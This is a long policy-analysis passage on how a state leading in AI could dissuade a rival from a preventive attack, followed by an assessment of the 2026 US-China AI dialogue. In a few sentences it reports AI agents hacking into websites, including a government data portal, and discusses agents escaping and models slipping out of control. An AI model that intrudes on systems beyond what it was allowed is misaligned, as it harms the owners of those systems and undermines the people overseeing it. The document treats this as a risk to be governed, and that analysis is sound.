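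In the running example, suppose the trailing state will receive 0.25 a year if it doesn't attack. An attack is worth 0.30 a year to it, so the leading state threatens a punishment that would do 0.10 of damage. The trailing state expects certain punishment if it attacks and a 40 percent chance of punishment even if it complies. An attack is then worth 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 and compliance is worth 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.21, so the trailing state complies.

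Now suppose the leading state doubles the punishment to 0.20 and makes its threat more convincing by giving hawkish legislators and allies the power to punish. If the trailing state sees an 80 percent chance of punishment even if it complies, an attack is worth 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and compliance only 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.09, so the stronger threat has made an attack the better choice. The trailing state is deterred by the part of the punishment it can avoid by complying, and this has fallen from 0.06 to 0.04.

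Pauly uses the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941 as an example of a warning without assurance. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. On 28 August its ambassador offered significant concessions, and a few days later President Franklin Roosevelt added two more conditions. Japan made further concessions, but the United States ended the talks. After negotiations resumed in November, Washington made ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did and would gradually ruin their defences.

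A loss frame can explain why they then gambled on a war against a much stronger country. But leaders who weighed gains and losses equally might also have attacked if they were sure peace would slowly ruin their country. Pauly admits that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by such a militaristic government. Under either explanation, more pressure without a credible way out was likely to make things worse.

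He recommends three ways to make an assurance more credible, each addressing a reason the target might expect punishment even if it complies. A target may face several demands backed by the same punishment, so the threatening state should attach a separate penalty to each. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by separating nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Allies or legislators may want to punish the target regardless, so the threatening state should show that it can control them. The target may also fear that complying will reveal new misdeeds, so the threatening state should show how much it already knows. Before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, the United States and Britain privately shared intelligence with it about its suppliers.

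Both agreements also show the limits of assurance. American and British air power helped topple Libya's leader eight years after its agreement, and the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. A trailing state will probably remember these cases when it hears a similar promise. Pauly's main evidence comes from four countries (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) that were much weaker than the states threatening them, so his three methods may not work on a nuclear power. Such a power would probably still find promises of restraint hard to believe, because a leading state becomes harder to restrain as its AI advances.

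In an AI crisis, a warning should therefore cover one kind of behaviour and one penalty. The leading state might say privately that it will suspend chip deliveries if the rival keeps breaking into its data centres, and resume them after 30 days without an intrusion. It should also show the rival which intrusions it has detected, and get its allies to agree not to add their own penalties.

Pauly also borrows a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Oye between extortion and explaining one's interests. The leading state could explain its interests by pointing out that it will have no reason to move its research to secret military sites if the intrusions stop. This is easier to believe than a promise because the leading state would rather not pay for the move.

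Davis adds in *Threats and promises* (2000) that promises work best on potential aggressors who want to avoid a loss. If the trailing state seems to be acting from fear of decline, the leading state should make its promise before its warning. An opportunistic state that expects an easy win may need to hear the warning first.

### Who inspects whom

An inspection reassures the government that sends the inspectors. If only one side has to admit them, its public may see this as a sign of defeat. The leading state's legislators will probably demand inspections of the rival before they agree to share anything. But the trailing state also needs reassurance, because it mainly fears what the leading state will do after its advance. The rationalist argument therefore supports inspecting the leading state as well.

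Iraq in the 1990s is an example of one-sided inspection. It let inspectors in and destroyed its weapons programme, but disclosed only what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually saw no benefit in cooperating further, telling his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", as Pauly reports from captured recordings.

Inspections of this kind may well have been humiliating, but Pauly finds that Saddam worried more about being punished for revealing new information than about looking easy to push around. Reciprocal inspections alone would not have solved that problem, because Iraq also needed a credible promise of sanctions relief. This suggests that a government that refuses inspectors may want to know what it will get for admitting them. The leading state should ask about that before redesigning the inspections to protect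 the rival's pride.

If only one state can read the tracking devices in AI chips, that state gains an advantage, even if China's stated fear that others could track Nvidia's chips was a pretext. If both governments had to use the devices and both could read them, the trailing state would have less reason to object.

Equal inspection rules are hard to design when one side has more sites than the other. Suppose the leading state has 100 large data centres and the trailing state has 40. Ten visits a year to each country would cover 10 percent of the leading state's sites and 25 percent of the trailing state's. Inspecting the same share of each country's sites would give both sides equal confidence, but "ten visits each" is easier to defend in public. One solution is to allow ten visits each but let the trailing state choose more of the sites its inspectors visit, while the leading state's inspectors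 visit randomly selected sites.

The leading state could also accept the first inspection. The trailing government could then tell its public that it opened its sites only after its rival did. Inspectors might learn something useful for an attack, so the first visit should be limited to a narrow question at a site whose location is already public.

### Where the advice agrees

Rationalists and psychologists would give some of the same advice for different reasons. Both favour reciprocal limits. Rationalists favour them because a government that can stop complying when its rival does has some protection against a broken promise. Psychologists would expect a government to see the exchange as fair more easily if it receives something for each concession. The government can also tell its public that the other side gave something up.

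Both sets of advice also favour an early agreement. Before the advance, the trailing state can still threaten a damaging war, which gives the leading state a reason to put deposits and payments in place. The leading state also does not yet regard its future advantage as its own, so it will probably find sharing it less painful. If negotiators wait for perfect information about AI's effects, they may lose both of these benefits.

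Both sides also support small, reciprocated steps. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly cites the psychologist Charles Osgood's 1962 proposal for "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", in which one state makes a limited conciliatory move and invites a response. Rationalists can treat each step as a test that risks little. Pauly also argues that reassurance complements deterrence, which fits the advice to negotiate while keeping forces that can survive an attack.

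Both sets of advice also favor starting with private talks between officials. Min and Katagiri warn that talks that begin with national leaders are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into public posturing. If officials settle the difficult questions first, the leaders can meet to announce an agreement rather than risk publicly failing to reach one.

### Thirty days to prevent an attack

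In a hypothetical crisis, the trailing state's intelligence service reports on day 1 that a company in the leading state is about three months from automating AI research, which would let its AI systems improve themselves with little human help. As in the running example, the trailing state puts its chance of winning a war at 0.50 now and 0.35 after this advance. Its leaders will decide on day 30 whether to sabotage the company's data centres and prepare for the war that might follow. The leading state's government learns all this from an intercepted message.

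A government following only rationalist advice would spend days 1 to 5 comparing its own estimate of the coming shift with its rival's, and would release evidence if the rival had exaggerated the danger. If the rival accepted the evidence but kept preparing to attack, a mistake about the balance was not the main cause. During days 6 to 15, the government would offer a full year's stake in advance and a guarantee of 0.22 a year afterwards, secured by chips in a third country. If the rival turned down even the advance stake, which nobody could take back, the offer probably addressed the wrong problem.

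During days 16 to 22, the president would announce the offer, to make it harder to break, and publicly threaten retaliation for any attack. If the rival replied with an explicit threat, that would suggest that publicity had made it harder to back down. In the last week, the government would demand inspections to check that the rival had stopped preparing to attack. If the rival refused but didn't dispute the payments, the inspection terms might be the obstacle.

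This sequence could fail even if it solves the commitment problem. The offer is worth about 3.0 to the trailing state over all future years, the same as an attack. But if accepting it under a public threat would humiliate the state's leaders, they would need an offer worth 3.5.

During days 1 to 5, a government following only psychological advice would open a confidential channel and stop its officials from talking about winning the race. A leak that produced angry protests would show that the channel was not secure enough. During days 6 to 15, the government would ask a neutral state to propose comparing any settlement with the trailing state's current position instead of with parity. If the rival's diplomats adopted the new comparison while its secret assessments still described an intolerable decline, the reframing would have failed.

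During days 16 to 25, negotiators would draft reciprocal promises and let the rival choose how to present them. If the rival's officials liked the wording but kept asking who would enforce it, the rival would need a guarantee rather than a better draft. The two leaders would announce the agreement in the last days. If intrusions continued afterward, that would show the agreement had changed only what the rival said in public.

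The terms would be easy to accept, but the trailing state would have no reason to rely on them. It could still expect only 0.15 a year after the advance, or 1.5 in total. Even a loss-averse government that measures from an equal share would demand about 0.27 a year, or 2.7 in total.

The combined sequence starts by slowing the shift in power so that the two governments have time to negotiate.

| Days | Decision by the leading state | What would show it was wrong |
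|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Propose a reciprocal pause through officials who already know each other. The company delays the last steps towards automation, and the trailing state stops its intrusions. Neither announces it. | Intrusions continue at the same rate, or the rival uses the pause to move forces into position. |
| 4–8 | Ask what the trailing state fears and which terms it would need. Release no test results yet. | Its officials talk about an imminent attack on their own country. The danger is then preemption, and both sides should first pull back the forces that worry the other. |
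| 9–15 | Place the deposit in a third country and offer the advance payment as part of a trade. | The rival refuses benefits that nobody could take back, even in private. |
| 16–19 | Let a neutral evaluator tell both governments whether the company has passed the agreed thresholds. | The rival's demands jump because the lead is larger than it thought. The guarantee then has to grow before any further disclosure. |
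| 20–23 | Warn privately about sabotage, with one penalty and a clear way to avoid it. | The rival asks whether the penalty will come anyway, or speeds up its preparations. |
| 24–30 | Have a neutral state propose the public text, with the same promises and inspection rules for both sides. Extend the pause while the first inspections take place. | Officials on either side claim victory, or the rival accepts the text but will not extend the pause. |

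The early steps are private because the governments can publish an agreement later but can't make a public threat private again. The guarantee comes before the test results in case they reveal a larger lead than the rival expected. The warning follows the offer so that the rival has something to lose by attacking, and comes a week before the decision so that the rival's leaders have time to discuss it. If the intercepted message had described a decision on day 5, the leading state would have to warn its rival at once, despite the risk of angering it further.

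The pause is the weakest part of the plan. Neither government can verify it well in three days, since automating research may depend mainly on software and leave little trace outside the company. A brief pause also doesn't stop the advance, and other companies might overtake the one that stops. The pause is meant to keep the trailing state's chance of winning close to 0.50 while the leading state sets up the deposit.

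The combined offer is worth about 3.0 without the extra 0.5 for humiliation. If the trailing state also measures losses from an equal share, it needs only about 2.7. It could accept even if it saw a nearly even chance that the leading state would break its guarantee and pay only 0.15 a year after the first payment. The offer would be worth about 1 + 0.9 × 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 2.35 if the guarantee were broken and 3.0 if it were kept. Protecting face and changing the reference point thus leave more room for doubt about the guarantee, but they can't replace it, because the trailing state would still refuse if it were certain that its rival would break the promise.

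### What to do first

A government may have less than thirty days and may be unable to take every step at once. The table suggests where to start and what to postpone. If the first measure does not change the rival's behaviour, the diagnosis is probably wrong or incomplete.

| What seems to drive the trailing state | First measure | What to leave until later |
|---|---|---|
| It expects an attack soon (preemption) | A private, reciprocal withdrawal of the forces that each side fears most | Explicit threats and sudden military movements |
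| It doubts that it will receive its later share (commitment problem) | An advance payment or a deposit outside the leading state's control | Test results that show how large the lead is |
| It misjudges the balance (private information) | Confidential evidence from an evaluator both governments trust | Larger payments |
| It compares every offer with parity or a lost position (loss frame) | A believable promise to protect what it most fears losing, with limits on both sides | Warnings, unless an attack is close |
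| It accepts the terms but cannot accept them publicly (face) | Private talks and reciprocal wording proposed by a neutral state | Public pledges that show who gave way |
| It fears that its rival will lose control of AI | Joint safety checks and prompt reports of incidents | Bargaining over shares |
| The cause is unclear, or there are several | A short reciprocal pause with private talks | Steps that neither side can reverse |

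## Which advice fits the talks between Washington and Beijing

The thirty-day plan was meant for a crisis in which a rival is already preparing to attack. The United States and China have not had such a crisis, but they have been discussing AI since 2024, and their talks show which parts of the advice governments take up in practice.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026. That May, Xi and President Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue would produce a "protocol", in particular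 to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

The first session took place in New York in September, during a round of trade negotiations. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would stay within the two countries' trade consultations.

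Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the visit had resulted in a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House described the results in similar terms but called the new forum, which would meet by November, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "China-US AI Dialogue", in a text quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The governments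 also disagree about which session was the first. China's commerce ministry gives that place to the September meeting, while the American administration described the November talks as the inaugural ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

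Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session of the dialogue. It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced. The two presidents are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting this year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

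### What each measure addresses

| Measure | Cause of attack it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Private information: was it an accident or an attack? | No published definition of an incident, and no deadline for reporting one |
| Exchange of testing methods | Private information: how does the other side judge its models? | Covers methods, not results |
| Statements on human control of weapons (2024 and 2026) | Preemption and commitment | No inspection and no penalty |
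| Military talks on unsafe encounters | Preemption | A memorandum on preventing accidents is unfinished |
| Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Commitment, through shared gains | Washington can stop them |
| Two names for one dialogue, and summit ceremony | Face | Changes none of the terms |
| None | Reference points | American claims of a lead make matters worse |

The incident channel could matter most in a crisis. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* piece quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The possibility is no longer remote, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

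A warning sent before the other side finds an intruder is much stronger evidence of an accident than a denial sent afterward, because an attacker would deny it too. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in its power grid and considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would have warned it first in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, a warning raises Beijing's estimate of the chance that this was an accident from 50 to about 92 percent. If Washington had a channel for warnings and sent none, the estimate falls to about 30 percent, whereas without a channel its silence would leave the estimate at 50.

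Washington might be silent only because the company whose agent escaped has not noticed or has not reported it. A channel between governments therefore also needs domestic rules that require companies to detect and report escapes. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a comment article by Gilad Abiri, makes a related argument that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

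The details remain unsettled. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not explain what would happen after an alert.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is vaguer still. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. It also asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the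 operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, an army could leave nearly every decision to machines and still claim to comply.

Each side would also have a motive to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He also expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits. A promise to wait for a human is therefore hardest to keep in the kind of crisis the governments made it for. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

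Talks between the two militaries are less ambitious and more concrete. Officials met in Washington for two days at the start of November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai later that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on the memorandum has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree about it. These talks are not specific to AI, but a collision near Taiwan during an AI race could easily become the preemptive crisis that both governments want to avoid.

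### The H200 as a shared gain

The sale of chips is the nearest thing to benefit-sharing. In 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese companies could buy under an American licence, but few bought it. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, was already unsure in December 2025 whether China would accept the H200 even if Washington allowed its export. He added that Nvidia could not offer China degraded chips because "they won't accept that".

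The chip sales give China a smaller share of the gains from AI than they appear to. Chinese companies pay for the chips, so only a chip's value to them minus its price counts towards the 0.30 a year that the trailing state needs in the running example. That difference shrinks as Chinese chips improve. Future deliveries also depend on a licence, though chips already in China are hard to take back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting through data centres abroad. The terms can therefore change quickly for a Chinese company that plans around rented American chips.

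### What each theory would call missing

A rationalist would look first for a penalty for breaking promises and would find none in the AI talks. In the running example, the leading state must risk losing at least 1.5 times the yearly stake if it breaks its promise, and nothing the two governments have announced would impose a loss close to that size. They also have not announced an advance payment, an inspection or a deposit in a third country. They have not made the mutual promise to leave each other's AI programmes alone that Mazarr proposed for RAND.

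China does, however, have a penalty it can impose outside the AI talks. It controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for semiconductors and weapons. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, and in late November 2026 extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The truce itself expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund reads the extension as a pause in restrictions aimed at the United States, not an end to China's system of controls, since exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users.

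This resembles the escrow that Patell and Guest propose, with the advantage that China needs no third party to enforce it. If Washington broke a promise about AI, Beijing could stop the shipments. But Beijing has tied the suspension to tariffs, not AI, and American officials are urging other economies to find different suppliers. The threat will therefore probably weaken in the same years that an American advance in AI would make it more necessary.

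The promises also may not outlast the people who made them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. Trump meant this as reassurance, but he has two years left in office, and an assurance limited to their time in charge would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about the type-shift problem.

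The talks fall short of the psychological advice on reference points. At the APEC summit Trump said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", a day or two before Bessent's remark about Chinese chips. Both statements encourage Chinese officials to compare their country with the United States and see it as behind. The word "superintelligence" could have the same effect, although Trump seems to use it simply as another name for AI, so it is weak evidence of what he expects the technology to do.

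Xi has spoken of "a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This phrase could help, because a government that judges its position by whether relations are stable has less reason to feel that it is losing than one that judges it by who has the better models. Because the phrase is Xi's own, American officials can adopt it without seeming to tell China to be content with second place.

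Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, adopted part of this advice on 1 December. He said that the United States wanted "strategic stability", that it was not trying to strangle China or change its regime, and that taking China "exceptionally seriously" was a mark of respect. He also insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the region, which again raises the question of rank. His promise about regime change is the kind of restraint that matters most to a government that fears for its survival. But he gave up nothing to make it, and a later official would be free to withdraw it.

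A psychologist would also object to how the Shenzhen understanding became public. An American minister announced on television what the Chinese president had agreed to, in stronger terms than the Chinese foreign ministry had used. Beijing did not dispute the claim, but if it had felt obliged to deny it, the two governments would have lost both the understanding and some goodwill.

### What Beijing responds to

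Rationalists expect China's behaviour to change when the gap in capabilities changes or when a promise becomes easier or harder to enforce, while psychologists expect it to change when someone insults China or threatens its status. There were several occasions to compare these predictions in November 2026.

| What happened | What it threatened | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| A spying scandal at Nvidia involved a suspected Chinese agent | Mainly status | Called the accusations "a smear" and went ahead with the summit |
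| Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips (16 November) | Mainly capability | Objected and threatened countermeasures, but gave Trump an unusually warm welcome two days later |
| Bessent called Chinese chips "many years behind" (20 November) | Mainly status | Extended the suspension of its mineral ban four days later |
| Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods (25 November) | Mainly income | Called for talks and reserved the right to respond |

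Neither the insults nor the restrictions led to visible retaliation within days. This fits poorly with a simple version of either theory, and worse with the psychological one, because a calculating government may tolerate a restriction for the sake of a larger bargain, while a government whose pride is wounded is supposed to find it harder to wait. In 2025, by contrast, Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of H20 chips soon after Howard Lutnick's remarks about addiction, which looked more like a reaction to an insult.

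Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping the spread of export controls, because officials in Beijing know that divisions within his administration are behind the latest ones. She thinks it important that China not reimpose its controls on rare earths, because that would destroy the truce. On this view, Beijing was patient because it had a truce to protect until January. Beijing also extended the suspension of its mineral ban by two months, which fits this view because it keeps the threat of a ban close. If it had trusted Washington, it might have suspended the ban for another year, as it did in 2025, and if it had wanted to punish an insult, it could have let the suspension lapse.

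Defenders of the psychological account can reply that public respect may have made the insults easier to ignore. Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by meeting Trump at the airport himself, and Trump called him a friend before the cameras. The evidence can't rule this explanation out, since the insults and the flattery came in the same week. It also suggests that the trailing state can protect the leading state's face, which the advice so far has overlooked. Xi seems to have judged that a president who felt honoured would be more likely to restrain his officials.

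Chinese officials talk about both respect and terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called for more cooperation on AI and opposed treating everything as a matter of security, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report. He also said that China was not the United States and would not become another one. "Reciprocity" can mean equal standing or that each side gives something up, so the official language fits either account.

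The most specific Chinese proposals look rationalist. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. September had been too short for details, this person said, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The article then suggests three things to work on:

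- a shared way of grading risks, so that both governments mean the same thing by a "major risk" or a serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how soon, what to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard

The second item is a request for a penalty, which the September agreement lacked. The third is partly about status, though a government that feared being held to rules written in Washington would make the same request.

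Chinese scholars mostly ask for practical steps. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that the leaders had already agreed on a range of issues and that working teams should now carry out those agreements. He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, wanted Washington to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced, such as the new chip rule. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the talks could cover AI's effects on society, such as youth employment, and that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Wu and He were speaking to a state newspaper and would be unlikely to tell it that their government was acting out of hurt pride, so their silence about insults is weak evidence that it was not.

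The poor sales of the H200 are compatible with both theories. Chinese companies may be unwilling to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, or Chinese officials may resent the offer of anything less than the best. If Washington offered a better chip under the same licence and orders rose, quality or status was probably the obstacle. If it sold the H200 under a contract that it could not cancel for five years and orders rose, the obstacle was probably fear of being cut off. (If neither helped, the likeliest explanation would be that Beijing wants a market for its own chips whatever the Americans offer.)

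On balance, the rationalist account better explains when Beijing agreed to its commitments in the autumn of 2026 and how long they were to last, while the psychological account better explains how the two governments presented them. The record covers only a few months in which both presidents wanted the talks to succeed, so it can't show how Beijing would respond to an insult if it had no truce to protect.

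### Perhaps neither side expects to lose for good

Both theories predict an attack only if the trailing state expects to fall behind and stay there. If Chinese leaders do not expect this, their restraint is not evidence that the talks are working.

Suppose the trailing state now receives 0.40 a year and will keep receiving it unless its rival makes a lasting advance, which would cut this to 0.15. Attacking now is worth 0.30 a year. If we ignore the time before the advance, a government that weighs gains and losses equally will attack only if it thinks the chance of a lasting advance is above 40 percent, since 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

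The threshold for a loss-averse government depends on its reference point. By the earlier loss-aversion formula, a government that measures from an equal share attacks only if it puts the chance of permanent inferiority above about 55 percent. One that measures from what victory would bring attacks above about 22 percent. A government that thinks permanent inferiority unlikely, at say 10 percent, keeps the peace in all three cases, even if no one offers it a guarantee or tries to spare its pride. But if "winner takes all" talk moved its reference point from an equal share to total victory, its margin of safety would shrink by more than half.

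Some signs suggest that China is in this position. Mazarr noted that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not expect a profound disadvantage. Weak demand for H200s is another sign, because a government that expected a chip shortage to decide its fate would probably have encouraged companies to buy as many as they could. In December 2025, Xin Qiang of Fudan University was confident enough to warn that American chipmakers risked losing the Chinese market for good as Chinese alternatives improved. However, he too was speaking to a state newspaper, and a government that was privately worried would also want the world to believe that its chips were catching up.

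American officials are confident as well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. A president who thought China was about to overtake the United States would be more likely to see every exchange of testing methods as helping a rival. Chan also considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

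If both governments expect to do well, they can talk comfortably, but they have little reason to agree to large sacrifices. This would explain the record better than either theory of attack does. It would also mean that the talks could become much harder just when they are needed, because if one country pulled far ahead, the other would have more to fear and the leader would have less reason to offer terms. A good time to make an agreement is therefore while both still expect to do well.

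Bessent says Chinese chips are many years behind, while Chinese scholars speak of strong domestic research, and both sides can't be right to be confident. If an American breakthrough publicly proved Bessent right, Chinese leaders might have to revise their view of the balance within weeks. A rush to buy foreign chips would be one sign that they had done so.

### What the two governments could do next

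Rationalists would begin with the incident channel, because both governments have already agreed to it. The next step is a short text that defines perhaps three kinds of incident, such as an AI agent entering the other country's infrastructure, the theft of a model's weights, and a loss of control over a model. It would set a deadline for reporting, for example 24 hours after the government learns of the incident, and name an office on each side that is always staffed. A mild penalty would be enough at first. If one government failed to report, the other could suspend the exchange of testing methods until it received an explanation.

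The second step would be to write down the Shenzhen understanding and specify which decisions it covers. The governments could begin with the decision to open fire on the other country's forces, where machine error would be most dangerous, and leave out intelligence analysis. Neither could check what the other's software did in a battle, but they could at least compare their written rules and run joint exercises on the kind of scenarios Liao says are lacking.

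The third would be Mazarr's mutual promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with preventive attack, and the hardest to verify, because most sabotage would be covert.

Psychologists would start with what officials say. Washington could keep its claims about the American lead for domestic audiences that need to hear them, and leave them out of interviews about agreements with China. The two governments could also agree before a meeting on what each will announce afterward, which would have avoided the mismatch over military decisions. They can keep using two names for the dialogue, since this does no harm and neither government has to give way in front of its own public.

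A joint project would give Chinese leaders something to show for their restraint. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks both sides may want to begin with something relatively easy, like farm trade, to build trust. In AI, that might be a shared test for whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons, a danger both governments take seriously. Each country could keep its results private, and both would get credit for the test.

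| Step | Obstacle in Washington | Obstacle in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Define incidents, with a deadline and a penalty | Trump rejects "globalist regulation" of AI and has been reluctant to add guardrails | An honest report could reveal how far Chinese models have advanced |
| Put the understanding on military decisions in writing | Officials already disagree about a simpler memorandum on accidents | The armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions |
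| Promise not to attack AI programmes | The promise would bind the United States even if it feared losing its lead | An unverifiable promise is worth little to the weaker side |
| Stop public claims of a lead | Trump treats the lead as an achievement | State media also gain by praising Chinese technology |
| Build a shared safety test | Critics may call it help for a rival | Beijing would prefer a larger role for the United Nations |

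Some of these obstacles may change. Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections, and at least one Democrat in Congress, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Yuyuan Tantian also quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could try cooperating with China while the federal government moves more slowly. California could agree on safety tests for the companies based there. But it has no authority over export controls or the armed forces, so it can't offer what China would most want from a commitment.

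Mistrust over existing promises will make new ones harder to agree on. Washington says Beijing has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths. At the end of November, three American agencies warned companies that new Chinese rules could put their assets at risk of seizure, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. These quarrels are not about AI, but the ministers who have to settle them are also responsible for the AI talks.

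For that reason, both theories would probably support moving the AI dialogue out of the trade negotiations before the truce ends on 10 January. Otherwise, a tariff dispute could close the channel for AI incidents, and each government might then read the other's silence as a sign of an attack. Separating the talks would be difficult because trade is where both sides have something to exchange. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI talks because they already lead the trade talks, and an official who dealt only with AI might have less access to either president. As a compromise, Bessent and He could keep the dialogue while a separate office runs the incident channel, with a written promise from both governments to keep it open whatever happens to tariffs.
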